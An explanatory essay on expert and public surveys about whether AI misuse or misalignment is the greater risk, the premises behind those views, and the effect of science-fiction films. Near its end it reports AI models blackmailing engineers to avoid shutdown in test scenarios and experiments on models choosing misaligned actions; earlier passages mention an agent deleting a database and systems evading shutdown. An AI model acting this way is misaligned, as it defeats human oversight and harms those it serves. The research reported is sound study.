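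The two methods can produce very different rankings. Overreliance and unsafe use, which is mostly human error, ranked 8th among top concerns but 20th for severity. Both methods rank misuse above misalignment, though the top-three question gives misuse a clearer lead. Nearly half the panel claimed expertise in misalignment, but at most 21.6% put it in their top three, so many of those specialists probably worried more about other risks.

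The "dangerous capabilities" category could change the order by itself. It covers AI systems that gain abilities such as deception, weapons design, hacking and copying themselves, and its definition says that harm may come from malicious people, misaligned systems or plain failure. Saeri and colleagues explain in a footnote that harm belongs under weapons and cyberattacks if it needs a human to use AI as a weapon, and under dangerous capabilities if it could arise in any of these ways. They admit that the two categories overlap in practice.

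Some experts clearly had misuse in mind when they rated it. One cited casualties from AI-enhanced drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and another wrote of "the potential for catastrophic misuse". If every expert thought that way, the two risks with the highest chance of catastrophe would both be misuse. If most pictured a system that deceives its developers and copies itself to other computers, misalignment would top the severity table. The experts weren't asked to divide their rating by cause.

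The experts also disagreed about what counts as an AI pursuing its own goals. One included a coding agent that deletes a company's database while working on a subtask, and pointed out what the same mistake would do to an airline passenger database. Another doubted that any existing AI could create its own goals. These two experts may have agreed about how today's systems behave and still given very different ratings, because one was rating a wider category.

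The severity scale may lower misalignment's ranking. Its top level covers everything from $100 billion in losses to an existential threat to humanity, so a ruinous wave of cybercrime and human extinction can receive the same score. The scale therefore gives no extra weight to extinction, which is some people's reason for ranking misalignment first. The five-year period also excludes harm that only later, more capable systems would cause.

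The absolute probabilities also deserve some suspicion. Specialists gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do, and that worried people may be more likely to volunteer. If these biases raised all the ratings by similar amounts, their order would stay the same. But the team found that experts disagreed more about misalignment and dangerous capabilities than about risks with a historical record, such as cybercrime.

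### A 2023 survey that rated scenarios

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published in major AI conferences and journals how much concern various AI scenarios deserved. *Thousands of AI authors on the future of AI* reports that the share answering "substantial" or "extreme" was 86% for the spread of false information, 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for dangerous groups making powerful tools such as engineered viruses, 73% for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and 71% for worsening inequality. The survey also asked about a catastrophe from a powerful AI with badly set goals, which ranked below these five.

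So misuse also led in 2023, when respondents could express concern about every risk at once. The survey also asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that roughly 40% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes.

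This is compatible with the 3.4% in London who named existential risk, because someone who sees a 10% chance of disaster may still worry more about something else. Like Quinnipiac's question about human survival, the probability question doesn't specify the cause.

O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking such a question treats researchers as if they had special access to the future and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. They also note that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk. These are fair reasons not to read the probabilities as forecasts. Their own question has the opposite limitation, since it records what is most on people's minds but not how likely they think it is.

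### Tool or agent

Field asked what experts who dismiss catastrophic risk believe about AI itself, a narrower question than the other teams asked. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Fewer than a tenth were safety researchers, most of whom came from a fellowship programme that Field also took part in.

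The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters. Those in the cluster Field calls "AI as a controllable tool" tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals or drives of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that people overstate catastrophic risks. Those who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" tended to expect sufficiently advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

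Neither view dominated. Of the respondents, 37% agreed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, 35% that people can always turn them off, and 51% that drives for self-preservation will emerge. The clusters also overlap. Since 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

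The groups disagreed most about whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.29, academics 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. Their averages were much closer on whether self-preservation drives will emerge, at 3.71, 3.35 and 3.36 respectively. Many academics seem to expect such drives but don't conclude that they would make an AI impossible to stop. The sample included at most ten safety researchers, so one or two different answers could shift their averages a lot.

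Field also tested how well the experts knew the vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that a system with almost any goal has reason to seek certain other things, such as staying switched on, because they help it reach the goal. Only 21% knew the term fairly well or better, and 63% had at most heard of it. Field's abstract says 21% had "heard of" the term, which overstates the gap. For "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 58% had at most heard of the term.

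People who knew these ideas were less likely to hold the tool view. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, against 41% of the rest. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% believed that AIs will remain tools, against 41% of the rest. Each familiar group had only about two dozen people, so the 15% may be as few as four people. Knowing instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking catastrophic risks overstated, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

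Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. But scepticism could just as well cause the unfamiliarity, because people who find the idea far-fetched have little reason to read about it. Field's own experiment gives some support to this second explanation. He had each participant read one of four short texts, including a warning by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the texts' effects didn't clearly differ. A few minutes of reading is a weak intervention, but if unfamiliarity were the main obstacle, a good short explanation should have changed opinions more.

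None of the nine statements mentioned misuse, so the survey can't show how many of these experts would rank misuse first or whether those who hold the tool view would do so more often than the rest.

### The age of the answers

All these papers are newer than the opinions they report. O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026, 20 months after receiving the last questionnaire, and the answers are 29 months old as of December 2026. The Delphi ratings were published in June 2026 but date from autumn 2025. Grace and colleagues' scenario ratings are three years old. Field doesn't say when the survey ran, but the paper is from 2025, so its responses predate 2026.

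Experts' views can shift quickly. Field notes that the release of ChatGPT significantly changed how respondents to earlier surveys saw progress towards human-level AI. The London researchers answered in mid-2024, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that replied and then waited. By late 2026, agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

One Delphi expert expected models to manage tasks of 40 to 80 hours by 2030, and argued that misaligned agents that can work that long could mount sustained attacks on critical infrastructure. An expert with the same view would presumably be more worried now. But models that can do longer tasks are also more useful to human attackers, so a reader can't tell from progress on task length alone whether the worry about misalignment or the worry about misuse has grown more.

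The surveys measure different things, so they can't be lined up to show a trend. The 3.4% for existential risk in 2024 is a share of people, while the roughly 17% for misalignment in 2025 is an average probability from a panel of risk specialists. Any difference between the London researchers and Quinnipiac's American adults of September 2026 could be due to expertise, nationality, wording or the two years between the surveys. A team could learn much more by asking a similar sample the 2024 question again and sorting the answers with the same codes. Without that, the London figures are a baseline for what AI researchers worried about before agents became common.

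## Find the premise behind the ranking

Surveys record which danger people put first but rarely why, and the reason determines what evidence should change their minds. Interviews and recorded debates are good sources for the premises behind a ranking because people have room to explain themselves, but they are poor evidence of how many people hold each premise.

### Conversations with 97 researchers in 2022

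In February and March 2022, about nine months before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI. According to the project's website, Gates's *Interviews*, 92 were randomly selected from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences in 2021, and the other five were outside recommendations.

People were randomly selected to receive an email, but they chose whether to talk. Gates later estimated from memory that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors responded, and thought this favoured sociable people who had time or wanted the payment. The sample was also young, with a median age of about 30. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so it probably attracted few people who already had strong views on it.

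Gates put two arguments to them, using the example of an AI that runs a company. The alignment argument starts from how hard it is to turn human values into a formula. An AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone may still do something its owners never meant, and a highly intelligent system that misses its designers' intentions is dangerous. The other argument is about instrumental incentives, such as the incentive to stay switched on. If the AI's plans fail whenever people shut it down, it has a reason to leave awkward facts out of the memo it sends them for approval.

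At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the alignment argument valid, and 55 said the same of the argument about incentives. These counts are generous because they include anyone who ever agreed. Of the 95 people who answered, 58 called the alignment argument invalid at some point, so at least 18 called it both valid and invalid.

The people who rejected the alignment argument commonly gave one of five reasons:

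- Developers will solve these problems in the normal course of building AI.
- Humans have alignment problems too, which limits how much worse a misaligned AI could be.
- Developers will test systems and catch the faults before release.
- Nobody will give an AI the kind of objective that causes the trouble.
- Alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

Three of these are predictions about what developers will do. None of the three is about misuse, but someone who accepts one may still rank misuse first, only because they no longer count misalignment as a risk.

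Expectations about timing mattered too. People who thought advanced AI would never arrive were less likely to accept the alignment argument. Of the 73 who thought it would arrive eventually, only 32% gave a date within 50 years. Gates's script used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as its example of the state of the art, so many of these people might give a different forecast now.

### Why 17 of 97 is not a poll result

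Seventeen interviewees said they were more concerned about people misusing AI than about misaligned advanced AI. Gates did not ask all 97 interviewees to compare the two. The 17 brought it up themselves while discussing the arguments above, and many of the other 80 might have agreed if asked. So 17 out of 97, or 18%, is not a good estimate of the share of AI researchers who put misuse first. Dividing instead by 29, the number of people with any tag from that part of the conversation, gives 59%, which is no better. We can conclude only that at least 17 interviewees held this view and thought it worth raising.

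The tags are also unreliable. One person who had not conducted the interviews did most of the tagging, and Gates occasionally corrected it but did not check it all. Gates also skipped some questions when an interviewee seemed uninterested. And the misuse tag records a conclusion without its premise, so an interviewee who thought AI could never have aims would get the same tag as one who thought dictators were more dangerous.

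In a forum discussion that separated weapons, misuse and power-seeking systems, Gates wrote that the interviews had insights about power-seeking systems but not about the other two. Another interview study, *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety*, deliberately left out misuse. The interviewer asked people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, whether AI could plausibly lead to human extinction without bad actors using it as a tool. The study included only people who doubted this or thought the movement overrated AI safety. It collects objections to the case for misalignment, but it can't show how many of the objectors feared misuse more.

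Field's later survey did not measure how common the misuse answer is, because none of the nine statements in his questionnaire covered misuse. He built the statements from 42 of Gates's transcripts, using a language model to pull out the main objections.

Gates also emailed 86 people in late July 2022 to check whether the conversations had any effect, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had caused them to do something new in their work. Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had changed. Of those who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the rest. None of the 13 who had expressed some interest in doing alignment research reported doing anything new in their work.

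These effects look much larger than those in Field's experiment, where reading a short text barely changed anyone's opinions. A long conversation lets people raise their own objections and hear replies, which a text chosen at random can't do. However, Field compared ratings before and after reading, while Gates asked people to judge how much they had changed their minds. Some may have overstated the change to please an interviewer they liked.

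### What a reasoning chain contains

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to extract the premises directly from 491 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, a long-form American interview show, released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to summarise what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI, and to split each summary into reasoning chains.

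A reasoning chain consists of a conclusion, the premises that support it and the links between them. Koçak and colleagues distinguish five types of premise, illustrated here with invented examples.

| Type | What it claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | Something is or was the case | Criminals have used cloned voices to steal money |
| Forecast | Something will happen | AI agents will run power grids by 2035 |
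| Causal | One thing leads to another | Cheaper AI makes fraud more common |
| Evaluative | Something is good or bad | Present victims deserve help before future ones |
| Definitional | A word means something | A tool is a thing without aims of its own |

Most chains have between four and seven premises. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker left at least one premise unstated, and the models filled it in, assuming the speaker meant to be coherent. Guests nearly always stated their forecasts, but they left 43% of evaluative premises, 40% of definitional ones and 32% of causal ones implicit. A listener who wants to know why someone ranks misuse first may therefore have to ask for the premise that matters most.

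### The misuse argument step by step

Eight guests on the podcast gave a version of the argument that the danger is human misuse, not autonomous AI agency. It has three steps:

1. AI systems are tools that people direct, and they have no will or agency of their own.
2. The harm AI does comes from human decisions that it enables or amplifies, such as decisions to manipulate, to spy on people or to use weapons.
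3. Danger to civilisation therefore comes from human misuse and not from autonomous AI.

The argument depends on its first step, the tool view. Even if that view is wrong, the second step could be true of nearly all the harm AI has done so far, but that wouldn't rule out a different source of harm later. The second step also covers harmful decisions made at scale, which may be careless rather than malicious, so some of what these guests call misuse is probably human error.

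Koçak and colleagues count this as an optimistic argument because it plays down existential risk from AI systems themselves. An "optimist" in this study may still expect people to do a great deal of damage with AI. For example, the robotics researcher Sergey Levine concluded that current risks have more to do with unreliable systems and human misuse than with AI being too capable. The models classified this view as optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about reliability.

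Other guests feared misuse without relying on the tool view. Seven argued that powerful AI will end up in the hands of a few states or organisations, which will use it to monitor and control whole populations, possibly forever. Three argued that AI makes destructive abilities cheaper and easier to get, so that someone who wants to do as much harm as possible can cause a catastrophe. Both arguments work equally well if AI systems have aims of their own, so evidence of such aims would give these guests a reason to fear misalignment too, but no reason to fear misuse less.

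Four more guests reasoned that AI amplifies familiar, concrete problems such as fraud, bias and job loss, while catastrophe from advanced AI is speculative or far away. Their argument relies on a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive and a judgement about how much weight to give distant harm. It also covers more than misuse, since it includes job loss.

### What optimists and pessimists disagree about

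The team used the models to compare optimistic and pessimistic chains about existential risk and find where the opposing arguments diverge. Pairing 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones gave 9,182 pairs, after the team removed those in which both conclusions came from the same person. The two conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 of these pairs.

One pair is the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who thinks developers can manage catastrophic risks as AI gradually improves, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of superintelligence. Both men treat human extinction as unacceptable, but the models found seven points of conflict between them. Four would disappear if the two men agreed on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. That question is a root disagreement, meaning one that doesn't depend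 on any other. The other two roots are whether well-behaved AI systems could stop a rogue one, and whether the long history of people finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second chance.

The table shows the share of root disagreements that involved each type of premise, averaged across the pairs. The last column shows what the shares would be if people disagreed about each type in proportion to how often they used it.

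| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Expected share |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Factual | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Evaluative | 11.1% | 16.6% |
| Definitional | About 4% | About 6% |

Causal premises and forecasts together make up about two thirds of the roots. Facts are roots only half as often as expected, but evidence can still be useful. Speakers often choose facts because nobody disputes them, as when Yampolskiy points out that a perpetual motion machine is impossible. Evidence can also bear on causal claims, but it has to be about how something works. A longer list of AI incidents will do little to settle whether safety measures can keep pace with AI unless it shows how people caught the faults or why they missed them.

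The method produces different patterns for different debates. When guests argued about jobs, forecasts made up 47.8% of the roots. In the debate about AI companions, forecasts were no more common than expected, and values and definitions seemed to matter more, though that sample was too small to be sure.

These figures cover arguments about existential risk in general, not arguments about whether misuse is a bigger danger than misalignment. In his chain, LeCun plays down AI-assisted bioweapons as well as rogue superintelligence, so he isn't arguing that misuse is the bigger danger. Nobody has published the same breakdown for people who disagree specifically about the ranking, and the 40.1% figure might be quite different for them.

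The sample also has limits. One host chose the guests, and they were speaking in public, where people may give the reason that sounds best instead of the one that convinced them. The episodes span eight years, so a 2018 view of AI can be paired with one from 2026. The 12,761 root disagreements come from only 193 conclusions, each used many times. Koçak and colleagues allowed for this by resampling the conclusions, and an excess of causal disagreements remained, between 6 and 17 percentage points.

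A more serious worry is that language models did nearly all the reading. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted chains and accepted 196 without reservation. But they compared the chains with summaries the models had written, so the students could not have noticed anything the summaries left out.

For the comparisons between speakers, the paper reports only how well the models agreed with each other. The two models that worked independently both found about 74% of the conflicts over existential risk, and in 60% of cases they also placed the conflict in the same premises. When they matched, they agreed on the type of conflict 85% of the time. This agreement is enough to support the broad pattern in the table, but models trained on similar text can make the same mistakes. A conflict's type can also be ambiguous, since a disagreement about whether AI is "just a tool" could reasonably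 count as causal, factual or definitional.

### What people say when someone can question them

Researchers who interview people can ask about an unstated premise instead of guessing it. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports interviews with 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 about how AI might cause an existential catastrophe. Seven accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. One was more worried about the misuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

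Like Gates's 17, these numbers are minimums, because not every topic came up in every interview. McLean also warns that everyone in the sample already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long argued that misaligned AI is extremely dangerous, was available to take part.

The researcher Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the story, gave an argument for misuse that differs from the tool view. Turner thought an AI takeover was possible, but only if a human asked for one, for example if North Korea ordered a very capable system to kill everyone in the United States. Turner's reason was that language models had turned out to be good at working out what people mean. They can write a short program from a vague request without being warned about every way to get it wrong. This causal premise allows for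 AI that acts with great independence, so evidence that agents can carry out long plans alone shouldn't change Turner's mind. Turner should reconsider if there is evidence that agents understand a request and then do something else.

Nora Belrose, another of the specialists, put the chance of takeover at about 1% and the chance of permanent, extreme inequality caused by AI at about 5%. Richard Ngo expected the line between misalignment and misuse to blur. Four people stressed recklessness by AI companies, which would make human error a contributing cause even if the final disaster came from a misaligned system.

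The Forecasting Research Institute organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. People sceptical of existential risk from AI and people concerned about it spent months in structured discussion. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The concerned group's median was still about 170 times the sceptics', down from 250 times, and many participants did not attribute the changes to arguments they had heard during the project.

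Koçak and colleagues cite this project as independent support for their result, since it also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and causal beliefs rather than morals. It is a useful check because values that a podcast guest never mentions are much more likely to come up over several months. But it too asked about AI catastrophe in general, without separating misuse from misalignment.

The small changes also show that finding the premise may not produce agreement. People who disagree about what will happen in 2060 may have to wait for evidence. The institute therefore looked for earlier signs, usually settled by 2030, that each group expected to change its estimate the most.

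### Match the premise to the evidence

A simple way to find the premise behind someone's ranking is to ask whether they would still put misuse first if the reason they gave were false. For example, someone might say that AI is just a tool. If they would rank misalignment first after seeing a system pursue its own aims, their ranking depends on that view. If they would still fear dictators more, it depends on a premise about power, and experiments on AI behaviour are unlikely to change it. The same test works for someone who ranks misalignment first.

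The table applies this to the premises that came up most often in the interviews and debates, and to two that are easy to leave unstated.

| Premise | Type | Evidence that would weaken it | Evidence that would strengthen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems have no aims of their own | Causal | Systems that keep pursuing something nobody asked for, in varied settings and after correction | Agents that work alone for long periods and whose unwanted actions all trace back to their instructions |
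| People can always switch off a misbehaving system | Causal | Systems that get around a shutdown when a test gives them the chance | Shutdowns that keep working as systems become more capable |
| Developers will fix misalignment before release | Forecast | Faults that appear only in real use, or return in later models | Fewer such faults with each new model, under equally hard tests |
| Advanced AI is many decades away | Forecast | Systems that complete longer and more varied work without help | A long stall in progress despite continued investment |
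| AI does what people mean, so a takeover would need a human order | Causal | Systems that understand a request and knowingly do something else | Systems that respect the intent of a request even when ignoring it would earn a higher score |
| A misaligned AI is no worse than a badly behaved person | Causal | Many copies of one system making the same harmful choice at once | Failures that stay as small and local as one person's |
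| AI lets more people cause mass harm | Causal | Trials in which novices do no better with AI than with a search engine | Trials in which AI gets novices past the hardest steps, or real attacks that depended on it |
| AI will let a few people control everyone else | Forecast | Widely shared access to AI, with courts and elections still able to remove those in power | Governments using AI to replace the officials and soldiers who might have refused an order |
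| Present harm matters more than speculative harm | Evaluative | No measurement can settle it, though seeing what each choice gives up may change someone's mind | The same |
| If a person launched the system, any harm it does is misuse | Definitional | None, because this is a choice of words; agreeing on terms removes the dispute | The same |

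## Separate the claim from its film versions

Some people who rank misuse first defend that ranking by comparing misalignment to a film. In the London survey of AI researchers, a respondent who worried about malicious use set rogue AI aside as "a HAL9000-like or SkyNet-like scenario". HAL 9000 is the computer that kills astronauts in Stanley Kubrick's *2001*, and Skynet is the military network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films. Another respondent, whose answer O'Donovan and colleagues categorized under hype, complained that people see AI as an evil in itself, "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". Neither published answer explains why something that happens in a film couldn't also happen in reality.

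Films come up often when people talk about AI. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Asked for the first thing that came to mind about AI, 11% mentioned science fiction. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before the release of ChatGPT and half after, and 50 brought up science fiction unprompted. The share is higher partly because these interviews lasted at least half an hour and asked students for the best and worst futures they could imagine. One student had never seen *The Terminator* but still felt influenced by it.

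### Two opposite effects

Stories make a danger easy to picture, and people tend to judge an event more likely when an example comes to mind quickly, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. The political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that this is why experts and the public both turn to fiction when they discuss the end of the world. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, he points out that history offers few comparable real cases. The availability heuristic should make people worry more about misalignment.

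But stories can also make anyone who describes the danger sound unserious. Drezner was answering the cryptographer Matthew Green, who had divided the AI safety community into people with concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the institute's work on AI had a Terminator in it. If that made readers take the articles less seriously, films would push them towards ranking misuse first. Both effects are weaker for misuse, because people can picture a fraud that has happened to a neighbour without the help of a film.

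### Experiments on fear

Researchers have mostly studied whether fiction makes people more afraid. In an article for Good Authority, a political science site, Charli Carpenter and Kevin Young describe an experiment that tested whether calling autonomous weapons "killer robots" changed attitudes among a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. To test whether a reminder of science fiction made a difference, they asked half the sample which science fiction films and series they had seen, and then asked about the weapons. The other half got the questions in the reverse order. Neither the label nor the reminder had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. In a separate article, Carpenter reports that support for a campaign to ban the weapons was also the same with and without the label.

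People who had seen a lot of science fiction opposed the weapons more, especially if the film questions came first. This held only for the most devoted viewers. The order of the questions was random, but people chose what to watch, so their opposition may have other causes. The experiment is also an imperfect guide to misalignment, because using such weapons to kill is misuse.

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, tested pictures and text together, in the same March 2020 survey that Brewer and colleagues later used. Each participant read a sentence about AI solving the world's problems, a sentence warning that it "could spell the end of humanity", both, or neither. Each also saw either no images or images of the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, friendly-looking robots, or film villains (Skynet, a Terminator and the robot Ultron). Participants then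 rated their support for AI from 0 to 4.

The villain images had no clear effect by themselves. Support averaged 2.59 after the hopeful sentence and 2.41 after the warning, whichever images people saw. Among the 16 combinations, support was highest with the hopeful sentence and the virtual assistants (2.70) and lowest with the warning and the villains (2.22). That half-point gap reflects both the text and the images, so it overstates the effect of a picture of Skynet alone. Bingaman and colleagues describe the combined effect as small, but they showed each message only once, and a lifetime of watching films might have a larger effect.

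To study longer exposure, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,205 of the same people again about six months later. Watching science fiction did not by itself predict whether someone's support for AI had risen or fallen. It was associated with a more favourable change among people who followed technology news, and a less favourable one among people who often talked about technology with friends and family. These interactions, together with one between news and conversation, explained less than 1% of the variation in later attitudes.

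In *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media*, Nader, Toprac and colleagues (2022) asked more directly about takeover. Of the 1,222 Americans they surveyed in spring 2020, 228 thought AI could take over the world. People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely to think so than others. Of the 455 people who found AI in entertainment realistic, 24% thought a takeover was possible, compared with 19% of the 175 who found it unrealistic. Nader and colleagues report a significant relationship, but a five-point gap between groups of this size could easily be due to chance. Those who found the portrayals realistic were also more optimistic about AI's future, which doesn't suggest that films had simply frightened them.

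Films therefore don't seem to explain much of the public's fear of AI. But the average effect could be near zero because a picture of Skynet makes some people more worried and others more dismissive. None of these studies tested whether participants took a warning less seriously because it reminded them of a film.

### The effect nobody has measured

No published study seems to directly measure whether resembling a film plot discredits warnings about AI. Vicsek and Pinter suggest that people may dismiss real concerns for this reason, but they offer this as an implication of their interviews. They did find that a few students thought the films so negative that they became more positive about AI. Most students saw some truth in the films but typically placed the darkest scenarios 100 to 200 years away. Someone with that timeline can accept that misalignment is possible and still rank misuse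 first for any period they care about.

The closest evidence from another subject is about *The Day After Tomorrow*, a disaster film in which climate change suddenly causes a new ice age. Lowe, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *Does tomorrow ever come?*, surveyed British filmgoers and found both effects. After the film, viewers were more concerned about climate change, but they thought extreme events caused by it were less likely, and they had trouble telling the science from the drama. By contrast, an American study of the same film, described on the website The State of SIE, found that filmgoers were more likely than other people to believe that global warming could cause a new ice age. They were also more likely to be concerned about global warming (83% against 72%). The researchers allowed for differences in demographics and politics, but people who buy a ticket to a climate film may already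 differ in other ways.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* provides a usable layout: that 2026 experiment measured people's attitudes to AI, gave them a packet to read, and measured their attitudes again. For the missing study, everyone would read the same short account of a misaligned AI agent that runs a power grid. Only one sentence would vary:

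- One group would read the account with no comparison.
- A second group would read that the case resembles Skynet.
- A third would read that it is nothing like Skynet, which is what many advocates say.
- A fourth would read a comparison with a real industrial accident, to show whether any comparison has the same effect as a film.

Participants would answer Quinnipiac's question about humans and autonomous agents before and after reading. Afterwards, they would also rate how easily they could picture the event, how likely they thought it was and how much they trusted the writer. These ratings should be separate because a film could make the event both easier to picture and less believable. Another set of participants should read about a misuse case with the same kinds of comparison, since films also show terrorists with stolen superweapons. The researchers would need about 1,600 people in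 each group to reliably detect a shift of five percentage points.

### What resemblance can prove

A risk can be real even if it resembles a film plot. *The Day After Tomorrow* exaggerates climate change, but the climate is still warming. *Contagion*, a film about a deadly new virus, came out nine years before the Covid-19 pandemic. Many films, including the James Bond series, also show criminals and dictators misusing dangerous machines, so someone who dismisses rogue AI because it resembles Skynet but takes misuse seriously needs another reason to treat the two differently.

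Many films show machines turning on people, and a likelihood ratio measures how much weight those films deserve as evidence about real AI. The ratio is how many times more probable the films are if real AI systems could slip out of control than if they couldn't. Film-makers choose plots that sell tickets, and would probably have made these films either way. If so, the ratio is about 1, and the films shouldn't raise or lower anybody's estimate.

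Resemblance to a film is still a reason to check where a belief came from, since a dramatic idea can spread because it makes a good story. Someone who fears AI only because of *The Terminator* has no evidence for that fear, but other people may have better reasons for it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the dangers of misaligned AI, argued in a 2007 essay on generalising from fictional evidence that stories can't count as observations of how the world works, because writers invent the events in them. Each added detail makes a story more vivid but less probable, because all the details have to be true together. And once people have a story in mind, they tend to adjust from it instead of starting from what they know. Yudkowsky thinks misaligned AI is extremely dangerous, but by his argument a film is no reason to fear it. The argument applies equally to people who dismiss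 the risk because they don't expect the future to be like *The Terminator*. They have rejected one very detailed scenario and learned little about the others.

### What the films add

The remedy is to remove the details that films add and see what is left.

| In many films | What the misalignment claim needs |
|---|---|
| The machine hates people | The system pursues something that conflicts with what people want |
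| It becomes conscious | Its behaviour steadily brings about a result nobody intended |
| It has a robot body | It can use accounts, software or equipment, or get people to act for it |
| It suddenly awakens | Training gives it an unintended goal, perhaps gradually, and nobody corrects this in time |

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four details in the left column independently had a 50% chance of accompanying real misalignment. The full film version would then be one sixteenth as likely as misalignment itself, so a person could reasonably find the film absurd and still find the claim plausible.

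What the right-hand column describes is enough to cause some harm, but a catastrophe also requires a system capable of enormous damage and people who fail to stop it. Many researchers doubt one or both of these conditions, and their doubts deserve an answer based on evidence about AI systems. Javorsky's statement in Scientific American that real systems have "no malevolence" responds to the film version, but the claim doesn't depend on malevolence.

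People without specialist knowledge can make this separation too. Nader and colleagues showed clips from *Terminator 2* to focus groups of students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin. Only one participant called doomsday scenarios realistic. That person thought people were more likely to build an AI that was "very smart in one way but extremely stupid in another way" and that destroyed the world by accident while optimising some product than one like the film's. Others held something close to the tool view.

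The pseudonymous forum writer skluug argues that the comparison with *The Terminator* is fair and that its critics misremember the film. Skynet attacks after its operators try to shut it down, and HAL, in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, turns on the crew when they plan to disconnect it. Both act on the instrumental incentive to stay switched on, which is close to what researchers worry about. The first row of the table is therefore unfair to these two films, though it fits others. In skluug's view, denying the likeness is misleading and may confuse listeners who then hear a description of something very similar.

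This is right about Skynet's motive, and it is a good reply to anyone who thinks the idea depends on hatred. It is less clear whether advocates should mention the film. The comparison could help an audience grasp the danger quickly or make them stop listening, and nobody knows which happens more often because the experiment hasn't been done.

### Models that learn from the stories

A newer argument is that fiction could contribute directly to misalignment. Developers first train a language model to predict huge amounts of text (pretraining), including stories about AI systems that deceive people and resist shutdown. They then train it further to behave as a helpful assistant (post-training). If the model has learned from the stories how an AI is supposed to behave, it may also deceive people and resist shutdown.

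The argument became prominent in 2026, when the AI company Anthropic used it to explain blackmail by its own Claude models. In fictional test scenarios, some models had blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, one of them up to 96% of the time. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* considers whether post-training had accidentally rewarded this behaviour or had failed to remove it from the pretrained model. When the company ran a reduced version of its post-training on a smaller model, the misbehaviour fell only slightly and then levelled off, which favoured the second explanation. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the company as attributing the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

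Anthropic then trained a model on documents about the values it wanted Claude to have and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the new material was unrelated to the test. The result shows that stories can change a model's behaviour, but not that earlier stories about AI caused the blackmail. Pretraining text also describes many people who lie and threaten others to save themselves, and a model could have learned the same behaviour from them.

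In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They trained small language models from scratch on text that differed only in its content about AI. The models then answered questions by choosing between an aligned and a misaligned action, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the model's own values. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any post-training. The team wrote extra documents to match the first set of questions but not the second.

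| Text used in pretraining | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

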